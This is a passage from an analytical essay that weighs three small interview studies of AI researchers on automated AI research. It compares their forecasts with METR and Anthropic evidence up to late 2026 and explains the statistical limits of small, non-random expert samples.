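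Progress would speed up only if r, the ratio of λ to β, is above 1. The 90% ranges for r in the three subfields are 0.73 to 2.09, 0.38 to 2.71 and 1.07 to 3.21, so two of the three include values at which progress would slow down. With r at 0.73 and β unchanged, each doubling would take about 21% longer than the one before. As with Forethought's estimate, past growth in compute may have made these estimates too high, though Chan and colleagues also list omissions that may have made them too low.

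The paper also claims that one company could run the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers once AI reaches expert level. The calculation divides OpenAI's capacity of roughly 10 trillion tokens a day by 500,000 tokens, the amount a model produces on a task that takes a person up to eight hours. The result is 20 million researchers, uncertain by a factor of ten in either direction. The estimate assumes that expert-level systems would cost about as much to run as today's.

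The policy section is cautious too. It recommends that governments gain visibility into automated AI research, develop ways to steer and constrain an intelligence explosion, and prepare society to adapt. It lists measures that policymakers "should consider", including mandatory reporting, outside auditors inside companies, limits on how far capabilities can increase in a given period, and options to pause particular research workloads. It doesn't call for a general pause. It also warns that a government could abuse such powers by slowing down every company except one it favours.

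Pachocki and Clark put their names to a paper suggesting mandatory reporting by companies like theirs. This is more informative than an employee's praise for the company's products, because mandatory reporting could burden their own employers. Still, their affiliations don't commit OpenAI or Anthropic to the proposals, and an established company may welcome rules that its smaller rivals would struggle to follow.

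None of this shows how common these views are among AI researchers. Survey researchers know how many people they invited and can report how many disagreed, but people who reject a paper's conclusions don't become its authors. Outsiders don't know who declined to join, or whether they objected to the thesis or to a single sentence. Adding another hundred famous names would show that the view is respectable, which matters politically, but not what share of researchers hold it.

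The same people also appear repeatedly in this small field. Tom Davidson helped run the 2024 interviews with five researchers and is an author of the September paper. Ryan Greenblatt co-wrote the thought experiment about slow corporations, helped write the workshop report and commented on the September paper. Owen's eight interviews informed both the workshop's account of research work and at least one forecast in METR's pilot. Agreement among these sources that automated AI research could greatly accelerate progress therefore partly reflects their shared contributors and their use of one another's earlier work.

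## The interviewees' expectations against events up to December 2026

Few of the interviewees' expectations came with a date, but ten are specific enough to compare with events. Some are forecasts, and others are milestones that Field's participants thought would indicate a rapid acceleration. Participants who named a milestone did not necessarily expect to see it soon.

| Study | Expectation or milestone | Date | Position in December 2026 |
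|---|---|---|---|
| Eight, 2024 | AI automates engineering before hypotheses and analysis | By 2029 | Right so far |
| Eight, 2024 | AI assistance raises productivity by 20% to 50% at best (one participant) | By 2029 | Probably too low |
| Eight, 2024 | AI fully automates many research tasks (two participants) | By 2029 | Too early to judge |
| 25, 2025 | A 40-hour time horizon | Spring 2027 | Probably ahead of schedule |
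| 25, 2025 | 10,000 lines of code, all correct | None | Length reached, correctness unproven |
| 25, 2025 | AI trains a 7-billion-parameter model almost unaided | None | Partial demonstrations |
| 25, 2025 | AI proposes a new training method and verifies it at scale | None | Small gains only |
| 25, 2025 | Models stop reasoning in readable text | None | No public sign of it |
| 25, 2025 | Companies keep their most capable models internal | None | Partly met |
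| Five, 2024 | Progress 1.5 to 20 times as fast | After full automation | Untested |

### Forty hours by spring 2027

Participant 1 in Field's study made the most precise forecast in any of the three studies. The participant's working assumption was that METR's 50% time horizon would keep doubling every four months, as it seemed to have done since 2024. Reaching 40 hours might then take "another five doublings", or 20 months. Counting from August or September 2025, that gives April or May 2027.

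The arithmetic implies a starting point of 75 minutes (40 hours divided by 32), which the best systems had already passed. *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, by Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, cites a rise from about 40 minutes to over two hours between January and August 2025. Going from two hours to 40 takes only 4.3 doublings, which brings the date forward to early 2027.

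Progress since then seems to have been at least as fast as the forecast assumed. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives three hours for GPT-5, released in August 2025, and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released the following February, which is two doublings in six months. By May, Claude Mythos Preview had reached roughly 16 hours, according to Faster Please's *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it*. At four months per doubling, the trend from Opus 4.6 would reach 40 hours in about September 2026.

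That date is an extrapolation from a very noisy measurement. METR's 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6's time horizon runs from about 5 to 66 hours. At the bottom of that range, the horizon hadn't doubled in six months, and at the top it had passed 40 hours more than a year early. For a precise estimate, METR needs tasks that a model fails as well as tasks it completes, but Opus 4.6 could do some of the hardest in the set. The completion times for many of the long tasks are also guesses, because timing people on them is expensive.

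METR's update of 20 November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), found that these capabilities were also getting harder to measure. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the update added much longer and more open-ended tasks, and that some capabilities were still improving exponentially. Participant 1's forecast is therefore on course, and may have been several months too cautious.

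The forecast also wrongly treated every doubling as equally hard. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks. For AI, tasks that take a person 30 minutes are hardly more difficult than tasks that take 2 minutes, but outside that range difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

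Participant 1 had measured the four-month doubling time from 2024 onwards, when much of the improvement was still easy. OpenAI's o1, for example, had reached only 40 minutes by December 2024. This was a good reason to expect a slowdown, but no obvious one followed.

### How much a 40-hour horizon would mean

Four of Field's participants described a path from AI doing software tasks of one or two hours to AI handling research projects of 40 hours or more alone. A 50% horizon of 40 hours, meaning that a system succeeds at half of tasks that long, is a weaker achievement. Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes but an 80% horizon of only 27 minutes, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. If the same ratio held, a system with a 50% horizon of 40 hours would have an 80% horizon of less than four hours.

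The tasks are also tidier than research. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* lists differences that METR had acknowledged: software scores every task automatically, no task involves working with other agents, few require the system to conserve a limited resource, and few penalise mistakes. Witkin concludes that the measure provides almost no evidence about whether AI will replace knowledge workers. That seems too strong, since a model that can't do the tidy version of a job is unlikely to do the real one, though success on the tidy version leaves much uncertain about the real job.

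Evidence from inside the companies supports the milder criticism. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses data from OpenAI and Google to argue that AI handles much shorter tasks in their real work than benchmarks suggest. From June to October 2026, the length of tasks that AI could complete with 80% success in OpenAI's internal work grew far more slowly than either an extension of METR's trend or the *AI 2027* scenario predicted. These figures may partly reflect which tasks employees choose to give to AI. They also include little or nothing from Anthropic, which hasn't published data in the same detail. Even so, they are closer than any benchmark to what Field's participants imagined, and they suggest that AI will reach a 40-hour time horizon before it can complete a 40-hour research project.

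### Code, training runs and new methods

Participant 12's milestone was a model that could write 10,000 lines of code "and they are all correct", which the participant thought would be enough to rewrite most of PyTorch, a widely used library for building neural networks. The length of the code is probably no longer the obstacle. According to Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, Anthropic was claiming by late 2025 that Claude could work alone for more than 30 hours and build an entire workplace chat application similar to Slack.

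The "all correct" requirement is much more demanding. If each line independently had a 99.9% chance of being correct, a 10,000-line program would be error-free about once in 22,000 attempts. To have an even chance of writing an error-free program of that length, the model could make only about one error per 14,000 lines.

Anthropic's figures don't settle the matter. The company reported that AI wrote over 80% of its approved code in May 2026, but this includes only code that had passed whatever checks it needed, perhaps after several attempts. Field cites another self-reported figure, that Anthropic's engineers write eight times as many lines of code as they would without AI tools. Anthropic notes that this probably isn't an eightfold gain in productivity.

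Participant 25 wanted an existence proof, such as an AI system that could train a model with 7 billion parameters (the numbers a network adjusts as it learns) with careful prompting and very little human help. It wouldn't have to work every time. In his article, Field mentions two results that partly meet this standard. The engineer Andrej Karpathy built a setup in which an agent changes the training code, trains a model, decides whether to keep the change, and repeats the process. The company Sakana released an "AI Scientist" whose papers passed peer review at workshops. Neither result shows AI training a 7-billion-parameter model from start to finish, and people designed the surrounding system in both cases.

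Field also wrongly counts top results at the International Mathematical Olympiad among the milestones passed "since the interviews". His paper dates OpenAI's result to August 2025, when the interviews were starting, and Participant 1 described the competition as recent in the interview.

Participant 17 set a higher bar, requiring an AI researcher to propose a new approach to post-training (the work done on a model after its main training) and show that it works on models of around 30 billion parameters. The participant also forecast much more efficient pre-training within one or two years, which means by September 2027 at the latest.

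A test that METR ran on a small model suggests that AI models still had far to go in improving AI training. In the NanoGPT speedrun, volunteers compete to train a language model as quickly as possible, and 82 improvements have cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes how METR gave six AI models up to $10,000 each per run to improve on a record from March 2026. METR could not distinguish any improvement by GPT-5 or Claude Opus 4.1 from noise. GPT-5.5 made training about 1% faster and Opus 4.8 about 1.5% faster.

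METR estimates, very roughly, that a 1% gain costs $2,500 of human work, so people might have achieved about 4% with the same budget. The project's maintainer thought about 70% of the AI systems' ideas were usable in principle, but many weren't very original. The test was hard because the volunteers had already found the easy improvements. But the experiments were very cheap, because each training run took under two minutes. Checking a new method for a 30-billion-parameter model would cost far more.

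METR's November update included a more direct test of research judgement. METR asked AI models to design new evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Participant 21 had named this kind of judgement as a milestone, with models getting better at assessing research ideas, including in areas they weren't trained on. AI systems have sometimes beaten human experts at predicting which of two ideas would do better, but choosing between two finished proposals is easier than producing a good one.

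The eight researchers Owen interviewed in 2024 all expected AI to automate implementation first. These results and the July 2026 test of agents on two unpublished papers suggest that the researchers were right about the order.

### Readable reasoning and unreleased models

Participant 6 said it would be a major milestone if a model no longer used a chain of thought, the written reasoning that many models produce before they answer. There is no public sign that the leading companies have stopped using chains of thought. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan et al., 2026) still lists them among the records that make an AI system's work easier to audit than a person's. But a chain of thought may leave out part of what led to the answer, and outsiders can't inspect the companies' unreleased models.

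Another of Participant 6's milestones, that "we can't understand how the model works at all", is too vague to be assigned a date, because it was true of either every large model in 2025 or none, depending on what counts as understanding.

The expectation that companies would keep their most capable models internal has partly come true, since Anthropic's staff were working with better models than its customers had. METR learned of three unreleased Anthropic models that had finished training between July and October 2026. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, employees using the most capable one reported being about 12 times as productive on average. That was twice the gain they had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5.

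But a company always has unreleased models while it tests them, and OpenAI spent six months testing GPT-4 before releasing it. METR's list of Anthropic models includes one from 2022 that was never released. The prediction would be clearly right if the company never released the new models, or released only weaker versions, but it is too soon to know whether it will.

Participant 24, the forecasting researcher, thought that a lot of internal-only use of very advanced systems would indicate a fast takeoff. A delay of a few months before public release is weak evidence of one, but it does affect how much outsiders can see. Mowshowitz points out that anyone looking only at Anthropic's public models could still argue that its rate of progress hadn't changed, apart from one jump with Mythos. That argument is much harder to maintain when the unreleased models are included.

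The most common reason Field's participants gave for secrecy was that releasing a model would speed up rivals' research. Anthropic gave a similar reason for withholding evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) quotes Anthropic's explanation that the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers".

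### How much faster research has become

The same assessment is the best evidence on productivity, and late in the year it changed what the evidence suggested. Anthropic has a threshold for when AI speeds up its research enough to make two years of progress in one. In August 2026, the company reported that it didn't believe its models had reached that threshold. METR then spent 11 weeks with internal data and conducted about 15 interviews with key staff.

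METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, though it wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. On Anthropic's own index of benchmark scores, the estimate was 1.9 times, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute hadn't caused the acceleration. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's best guess that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration, along with its warning that this number is very uncertain.

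On the published numbers, Anthropic is therefore about as likely as not to have crossed its own threshold of two, since the estimate is 1.9 and the interval includes values on both sides. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but described the assessment as her colleagues' work, thought the company had already crossed it. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish agreed with many of METR's conclusions but wrote that it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up research. He also repeated METR's finding that AI couldn't yet make the most important contributions to training on its own, and promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis.

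These results count against the most pessimistic of Owen's eight interviewees, who thought a 20% to 50% productivity gain from AI assistance was "pretty optimistic". The comparison is fair because staff told METR that the speed-up still came mainly from assistance, not from AI working alone, but it requires converting individual researchers' productivity into a whole company's progress. By Greenblatt's rough formula, which has an exponent of 0.55, a company whose researchers all became 50% more productive would progress 25% faster.

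METR's central estimates imply much more than that. If progress doubled and AI caused 80% of the increase, AI alone made the company about 80% faster. At the bottom of METR's range, 1.3 times as fast, the same calculation gives 24%, almost exactly what the pessimist's upper figure implies. So the pessimist's estimate was probably wrong, but METR's results don't rule it out.

For a while, the evidence seemed to support the pessimist. In METR's 2025 trial, AI made experienced programmers 19% slower, though they mostly used Cursor Pro with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, which are now far out of date. IBM's *本当にAIでコーディングが速くなりますか?* reports that even after the slowdown, the programmers believed AI had made them 20% faster.

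That misjudgement is a good reason to distrust the 12-fold gain that Anthropic's employees reported. Taken at face value, the gain exceeds the "10x uplift" for researchers that Participant 25 had suggested watching for. But the figure comes partly from informal polls on Slack, which METR considered very weak evidence. In a May review of an earlier Anthropic staff survey, METR (2026) had already cited its own research on how difficult it is to get calibrated answers to such questions. Greenblatt's formula gives another reason for doubt, because if everyone really were 12 times as fast, progress would be about 3.9 times as fast, well above METR's range.

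The multipliers from Forethought's five interviews remain untested, because nobody has replaced a company's entire staff with AI. But Researcher 1's estimate, a multiplier of only 1.5 for the next three years of progress, already looks doubtful. If METR's central estimate is right, Anthropic got a larger multiplier from AI assistants, with people still running the research. This doesn't strictly refute Researcher 1's estimate, because the scenario's copies were no cleverer than the staff they replaced and METR's figure covers only well-specified tasks. Nor does it show whether the highest estimate, a factor of 20, is plausible.

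### Do researchers forecast AI well?

Experts have both overestimated and underestimated AI. In 1966, Good expected an ultraintelligent machine by 2000. In METR's trial, the programmers and outside experts all wrongly predicted that AI tools would save time. More recently, several well-informed people have underestimated progress.

In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) revisited a forecast she had made less than two months earlier. In January 2026, the longest measured time horizon was about five hours. The long-run trend pointed to somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year, but Cotra set her median higher, at 24 hours, because progress might recently have accelerated. Her 20th and 80th percentiles were about 15 and 40 hours. Opus 4.6 was then measured at around 12 hours, and by early March she thought her forecasts for software engineering were much too conservative.

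Ryan Greenblatt, whose formula appears above, expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, and METR's team, who also study the question full-time, hadn't expected substantial acceleration either, according to Mowshowitz. The broader field has also come to expect faster progress. Over eight years, the date by which respondents to the AI Impacts surveys expected machines to be able to do every task moved from 2061 to 2042.

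The errors concern different kinds of question, so they don't show that everyone should expect things sooner. The recent underestimates are mostly about scores on well-defined tasks and progress at one very unusual company. The programmers in the trial were too optimistic about how much a tool would help with real work, and Naam's data suggest that forecasters who extend benchmark trends to real research are still making that mistake. These few cases are also not a representative record, and people remember misses more easily than forecasts that turned out about right.

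METR's 2025 pilot with the Forecasting Research Institute should eventually provide a better test. The finding at Anthropic makes the experts' 20% chance of a threefold acceleration before 2029 look more reasonable than the superforecasters' 8%, but it doesn't resolve the question, which is about effective compute, not benchmark scores. Training compute at Anthropic hasn't been growing faster than before, so better algorithms would have to supply nearly all of the acceleration there.

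### From a steeper line to an explosion

A person can forecast benchmarks very well and still be wrong about an intelligence explosion. Participant 1's forecast of five doublings at four months each, for example, describes a constant rate of growth. If the gains were compounding strongly, later doublings should take less time than earlier ones. So if the horizon reaches 40 hours exactly on schedule, Participant 1 will have predicted the trend correctly, but it will have shown no sign of an explosion.

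Participant 10's argument from the sceptics' past mistakes has a related weakness. Sceptics have repeatedly been wrong that language models would never do some particular task, but that is weak evidence about whether each improvement will make the next one harder to find. Nobody has been able to test this second objection over several generations of automated research.

METR's result is more relevant because it concerns the rate of progress and not just its direction, but it fits both a constant pace and an accelerating one. Suppose that normal progress is one unit a year. At one company, AI assistance raises the pace to 1.9 units a year in October 2025, and it stays there. At another, the pace climbs steadily from 1 unit a year in October 2025 to 2.8 a year later, for an average of 1.9. By October 2026, both companies have made the same progress. If the second company's pace keeps climbing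 at the same rate, it gains 3.7 units over the next year, while the first gains another 1.9.

A single year of noisy benchmark scores can't reliably distinguish between these cases. METR thought AI's contribution was growing, which favours acceleration. It also thought other causes had played a large part in late 2025, which makes a one-off jump more plausible. The rate before October 2025 may also have been unusually low, which would make the jump look bigger than it was. METR found no major bottleneck that would prevent further progress over the next 12 months, but its understanding of the bottlenecks changed several times during the assessment and it wasn't confident in this finding.

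Anthropic's index also measures tasks whose results are easy to check, which are the tasks AI does best. If progress in AI eventually depends on choosing research directions, scores on these tasks could keep rising while the company's progress slowed. A stronger test of compounding would be whether the pace rises again in 2027 and whether models start to produce evaluations and research ideas that METR's staff want to use.

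## What a small, hand-picked group of experts can show

Interviews with five, eight or 25 people are a decent way to find out which views exist in a field, but they don't reliably show how many researchers hold each view, and they provide very little evidence about who is right. It may be years before anyone can measure whether the gains from automated research compound. Until then, these interviews are one of the few detailed records of what researchers expect and why.

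### The chance of hearing a view

Suppose one AI researcher in ten holds a particular view, for example that better chips matter more than automated researchers. If an interviewer picks people at random, each interview has a 90% chance of missing this view, and n interviews all miss it with probability 0.9^n. The chance of hearing it at least once is therefore

1 − 0.9^n

which is about 41% for five interviews, 57% for eight and 93% for 25. The table gives the same calculation for other views.

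| Share of researchers who hold the view | 5 interviews | 8 interviews | 25 interviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 97% | 99.6% | Almost 100% |
| 20% | 67% | 83% | 99.6% |
| 10% | 41% | 57% | 93% |
| 5% | 23% | 34% | 72% |
| 1% | 5% | 8% | 22% |

The larger study turned up some unusual ideas. Participant 23 told Field and colleagues to watch for a fall in "model spikiness", the unevenness that makes a model strong at mathematics and weak at creative writing. The participant reasoned that an uneven system would get stuck wherever it lacked competence, while an even one could improve itself in every respect at once. If one researcher in 25 would think of this, a study of five people would have had an 18% chance of recording it.

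These percentages are a bit high, because people don't mention everything they believe. If one in ten researchers holds a view but only half of them bring it up during the hour-long interview, the chance of hearing it in 25 interviews drops from 93% to 72%. Hearing every minority view is also harder than hearing a particular one. If ten unrelated views are each held by a tenth of researchers, 25 interviews would pick up all ten only about 47% of the time.

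The fact that nobody in a small sample raises an objection is also weak evidence that few researchers would. If none of 25 randomly chosen researchers raises it, the share who would have could still be as high as 11%, at 95% confidence. The limit is 31% for eight interviews and 45% for five, so nearly half of researchers might make an argument that nobody made in Forethought's study.

### When new interviews stop adding themes

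Interview researchers usually judge whether they have talked to enough people by looking for saturation, the point where new interviews add no new themes. In *How Many Interviews Are Enough?*, Greg Guest, Arwen Bunce and Laura Johnson (2006) tested how many interviews this takes, using 60 interviews with women in Ghana and Nigeria. They found the basic elements of their main themes after six interviews and reached saturation within 12. Monique Hennink and Bonnie Kaiser (2022) reviewed later tests and found that studies typically reached saturation after 9 to 17 interviews, especially when the participants were similar and the aims narrow.

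By this standard, five and eight interviews are too few. Field's 25 should be plenty, but his participants weren't very similar, and his questions ranged from training methods to treaties. If company researchers and academics think as differently as he reports, each group needs enough interviews of its own. His seven current company researchers are below Hennink and Kaiser's range, and his nine academics are at the bottom of it.

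A method for estimating how many species a collector has yet to find can also give a rough estimate of how much Field hadn't yet heard. I. J. Good, who made the original argument for an intelligence explosion, published the method, based on an idea of Alan Turing's. The chance that the next animal caught belongs to a new species is roughly the number of species seen exactly once divided by the number of animals caught so far.

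Field and colleagues report 21 mentions of five kinds of milestone, such as coding ability. Three more kinds seem to come from one participant each: losing the ability to understand models, models getting better at judging research ideas, and model abilities becoming less uneven. If so, three of the 24 mentions were the only one of their kind, so about one in eight further mentions would introduce a new kind. The estimate is crude because the paper gives no counts for those three, but it suggests that 25 interviews nearly exhausted the subject.

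Saturation applies only to the people an interviewer can reach. Someone who interviews 30 members of one social circle will stop hearing new themes fairly early, but researchers outside that circle may raise others.

### What "20 of 25" would mean in a random sample

The most quotable number in the three studies is the 20 of 25 researchers who named automated AI research as one of the most severe and urgent AI risks. If they were a random sample, a standard formula, the Wilson interval, would give a plausible range for the share of all researchers who agree:

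(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the share in the sample (0.8), n is the number of people (25), and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. The formula gives an interval of roughly 61% to 91%. The next table applies it to other counts from the interviews.

| Finding | Count | 95% interval if the sample were random |
|---|---|---|
| Automated AI research is among the most severe and urgent AI risks (Field and colleagues) | 20 of 25 | 61% to 91% |
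| Scaling trends will continue until AI matches human AI researchers (Field) | 12 of 21 | 37% to 76% |
| Companies will keep research-capable models internal (Field and colleagues) | 10 of 20 | 30% to 70% |
| An agent that can debug would significantly accelerate AI R&D (Owen) | 6 of 8 | 41% to 93% |
| An agent that can run well-defined experiments would do so (Owen) | 5 of 8 | 31% to 86% |

Only the first row would show that most researchers agree, and even there the true share could be three-fifths or nine-tenths. Owen claims too much in writing that eight interviews give a sense of how opinions differ and "even which opinions are more prevalent". If six of the eight share a view, the formula can't rule out that only a minority of researchers hold it, and the formula assumes a random sample, which Owen didn't have.

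### The people who said no

Field's sample wasn't random either. He and his colleagues invited 182 people and interviewed 25, of whom 20 shared the concern. The interviews don't show what the other 157 think, so the share among all 182 could be anywhere from 11%, if none of the others share the concern, to 97%, if all of them do. Narrowing that range requires an assumption about the people who weren't interviewed.

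Neither extreme is likely, but the result could still be well off, because people who worry about a subject are more willing to spend an hour discussing it. Suppose 100 of the 182 were worried and 20 of them (20%) accepted the invitation, while five of the 82 who weren't worried (6%) accepted. Then 80% of the interviewees would be worried, compared with 55% of the whole group.

For a majority of the invited researchers to share the concern, at least 72 of the 157 who weren't interviewed (46%) would have to share it. That seems quite plausible, but it is a guess about people who never answered. It also covers only the 182 people on the list, many of whom were included because they had written about self-improving AI or attended a workshop on a related subject.

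The errors could also go the other way. Field and colleagues say they deliberately included contrarian views, and if they succeeded, sceptics may be more common in the interviews than among AI researchers generally. Seeking a wide range of opinions helps interviewers hear more of the arguments, but it makes the counts a worse guide to how common each view is.

### Six of seven against three of nine

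Comparisons between subgroups are even less reliable. Suppose, for illustration, that 6 of the 7 company researchers and 3 of the 9 academics saw a clear path to automated research, counting anyone who took no clear position as not seeing one. The gap between 86% and 33% would look very large.

Fisher's exact test checks how easily chance could produce such a gap. The test keeps the total fixed at 9 of the 16 people seeing a clear path. There are 11,440 ways to choose which nine they are, and 688 of those ways give a split between the two groups at least as unlikely as the one in the example. That gives a p-value of about 0.06, just above the conventional threshold of 0.05.

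Changing one answer would change the p-value substantially. If the seventh company researcher had also seen a clear path, it would be about 0.01, which most journals would accept as a real difference. If one of the six had been unsure, it would be 0.31, which is little evidence of a difference. With groups this small, Claude could change the result this much by mislabelling a single transcript.

The test also accounts only for chance. Even a tiny p-value wouldn't show that working at a company changes people's views, because the academics were mostly more junior and the team recruited people in several ways.

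### Five guesses and the middle researcher

Even a very small random sample can be informative. For five randomly chosen people, the population's median answer will lie between their lowest and highest answers about 94% of the time. Each person has a 50% chance of answering above the median, so the chance that all five do is 0.5^5, or about 3%, and the chance that all five answer below it is the same.

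The five researchers Forethought interviewed gave estimates ranging from 1.5 to 20 times for how much faster AI would progress after full automation. If Forethought had chosen them at random from the leading AI companies, and everyone had answered the same question, a reader could be 94% confident that the median researcher at those companies would give a number in that range.

But the interviewers chose people they knew. Suppose that four-fifths of their contacts would give estimates above the median for the field. Five contacts picked at random would all be above the median 33% of the time, so the range of their estimates would contain it only 67% of the time. If nine-tenths of the contacts leaned that way, the range would contain the median only 41% of the time. More interviews within the same circle would help somewhat, but readers can't calculate how much without knowing how unusual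 the circle is.

Even a range that contains the median estimate may not contain the truth, since the typical researcher can be wrong about something that has never happened. A range is also a bad summary because its ends come from the two most extreme people. The median of the five researchers in Forethought's study is more informative. It is about 3.3, much closer to the bottom of the range than to the top, whether one uses their estimates for three years of normal progress or for ten. Two of the five answered about other periods, so the calculation uses their nearest available figures.

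A larger group could have given a better estimate of the median. With 25 random answers, an analyst can discard the seven lowest and the seven highest, and the remaining range will contain the population's median 96% of the time. Field's study is the only one large enough for this, but it has no numbers to use because its question guide didn't include a numerical question.

### Why 25 answers may be worth seven

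All these calculations treat each interview as new information. If two participants got their opinions from the same source, the second interview adds less than the first.

Statisticians measure this overlap with a correlation, ρ, which is 0 when participants' answers are no more alike than those of strangers and 1 when they always match. If every pair of participants has the same correlation, n interviews are worth only

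n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With ρ = 0.1, a fairly mild resemblance, 25 interviews are worth about seven, eight are worth about five, and five are worth between three and four. The interval for "20 of 25" widens from 61–91% to about 44–95%. No number of interviews could ever be worth more than ten independent ones, because the formula levels off at 1/ρ. Nobody has measured ρ for these studies, so 0.1 is only an example, but there are good reasons to think it isn't zero.

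Participants recruited through referrals may not be independent of each other. A participant who recommends a colleague probably knows that person from arguing about this subject. Field asked for people who might disagree, which helps balance the opinions but doesn't make the two people independent, because friends who disagree have often read the same papers and settled on the same few points of dispute.

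Some of Field's participants also shared an employer, since his seven current company researchers came from at most five companies. Participants generally told him that people around them had similar views, and Field and colleagues take this as a sign that the interviews reflect the position of whole institutions. If the participants were right, one interview provides evidence about the views of many people at a company, but a second interview there adds little. Participants may also overestimate how many colleagues agree with them, as people often do.

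The last source of overlap is METR's time-horizon graph. Field writes in his article that interviewees "kept citing" it when he asked about milestones. According to the paper, participants introduced this kind of measure as a key one in four transcripts. Participant 6 called the length of an AI system's work "the most naive thing" to look at and then mentioned METR's test. METR had published the measure only about five months before the interviews, so hardly anyone could have named it in early 2025.

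When several people cite the same graph, they are all relying on one organisation's measurement, not independently discovering that AI is improving exponentially. They are all right or all wrong depending on whether the graph is a good guide to research ability. The question guide gave interviewees another shared source by describing the *AI 2027* scenario to anyone who hadn't read it.

The experts' reasons are no less interesting because of this overlap, since a good argument doesn't get worse when two friends both believe it. The overlap matters when someone counts how many experts hold a view.

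### Why the three studies don't add up to 38

It would be tempting to combine the three groups into one sample of 38 people. The main obstacle is that they answered different questions.

| | Forethought's five | Owen's eight | Field's 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI system in question | 30 copies of each employee, 30 times as fast and no cleverer | AI over the next five years, then an agent that can do two specified kinds of task | Any system that contributes meaningfully to frontier models |
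| Work left to people | None at the company | Depends on the participant's prediction | Not specified |
| Compute | Grows at its recent rate, with extra compute for the copies | Not specified | Not specified |
| Period | 3, 10 and 30 years of normal progress | Five years for the predictions | None |
| Typical answer | How many times faster AI would progress | How much of the participant's own work AI would do | Reasons, worries and opinions about policy |

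A pooled count of these studies would record the same opinions as sceptical, optimistic or worried, depending on who did the interview. For example, a hypothetical researcher might think that AI will soon do most coding, and that experiments will then limit progress to about twice today's pace. In Forethought's study, she would be near the pessimistic end. Owen would probably have put her among the optimists, because she expects AI to do much of her work within five years. In Field's study, she would expect ASARA, doubt an intelligence explosion, and quite possibly still call automated research a severe risk.

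Even within a single study, small changes in wording change the totals. In Owen's study, five of the eight interviewees expected a significant acceleration from an agent that could run experiments, and six expected one from an agent that could debug. In his shorter write-up, Owen says that essentially all of them thought automating engineering would be enough for a substantial acceleration, though they disagreed about how good the engineering would have to be. The total therefore ranges from five to essentially all eight, depending on what the automated engineer is assumed to be able to do. There is also no agreed size for a "significant" or "substantial" acceleration.

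The studies seem to agree most about compute, but their participants made different claims about it. Most of Forethought's five participants named it as a bottleneck, as did three of Owen's eight, and it came up in 11 of Field's 25 interviews. Forethought's participants mainly meant the time experiments take. Owen's three were worried about the cost of running the AI agents, which Forethought's scenario assumed would not be a constraint. Some of Field's participants saw compute as an engineering problem that companies would solve. So although about 18 people mentioned compute in total, they did not all support any one claim about it.

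The reasoning from the two studies can be combined. Owen's participants explained which tasks take up their time, and Forethought's explained what would happen if those tasks took almost no time. Together, their explanations make a better argument about bottlenecks than either study contains, and that argument doesn't depend on how many participants held each view.

### How other fields use small panels

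A panel of five or ten experts can be reasonable. Engineers and scientists often consult panels that small about dangers for which there is little data, such as nuclear accidents and volcanic eruptions. They deal with the small number by testing the experts or letting them correct one another, rather than by finding more.

The mathematician Roger Cooke developed the best-known method of testing them. It has four steps:

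1. Each expert estimates the unknown quantity, giving a middle value and a range that they are 90% sure contains the answer.
2. They do the same for a set of test questions from their field, often about ten, to which the analyst knows the answers or soon will.
3. The analyst scores each expert on how often the true answers fall inside the stated ranges, and on how narrow the ranges are.
4. The analyst combines the estimates of the unknown quantity, giving more weight to experts with better scores and little or none to those who did badly.

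Ten test questions can be enough to identify an overconfident expert. If an expert's 90% ranges are accurate, about one true answer in ten should fall outside them. If five of the ten do, the expert is almost certainly overconfident, because someone with accurate ranges would do that badly only about once in 600 attempts.

In the Delphi method, which researchers at the RAND Corporation developed in the 1950s, experts answer separately and anonymously. The organiser then sends everyone a summary of the answers, usually with the reasons for the most extreme ones, and asks whether they want to revise their own. Over two or more rounds, the experts have to consider one another's arguments, but without pressure to defer to the most senior person.

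| Step | Cooke's method | Delphi | The AI interviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone answers the same precise question | Yes | Yes | Closest in Forethought's study, though two people answered about other periods |
| Experts say how uncertain they are | Yes, with ranges | Sometimes | Some gave ranges or said they had little confidence |
| Test questions with known answers | Yes | No | No |
| Better-scoring experts count for more | Yes | No | No |
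| Experts see the group's answers and can revise | Not normally | Yes | No |

The last row is the most frustrating because a second round would have taken little effort. Forethought could have emailed researcher 3, who thought 60 years of progress would take three, and explained that the other four had given multipliers between 1.5 and 10. The reply might have revealed a strong argument that the others had missed, or just a different understanding of the scenario. Field let participants adjust their answers for 48 hours, but without showing them anyone else's. Only one of Forethought's participants got Delphi feedback, by accident, when they learned during the interview that most of the others saw compute as a bottleneck.

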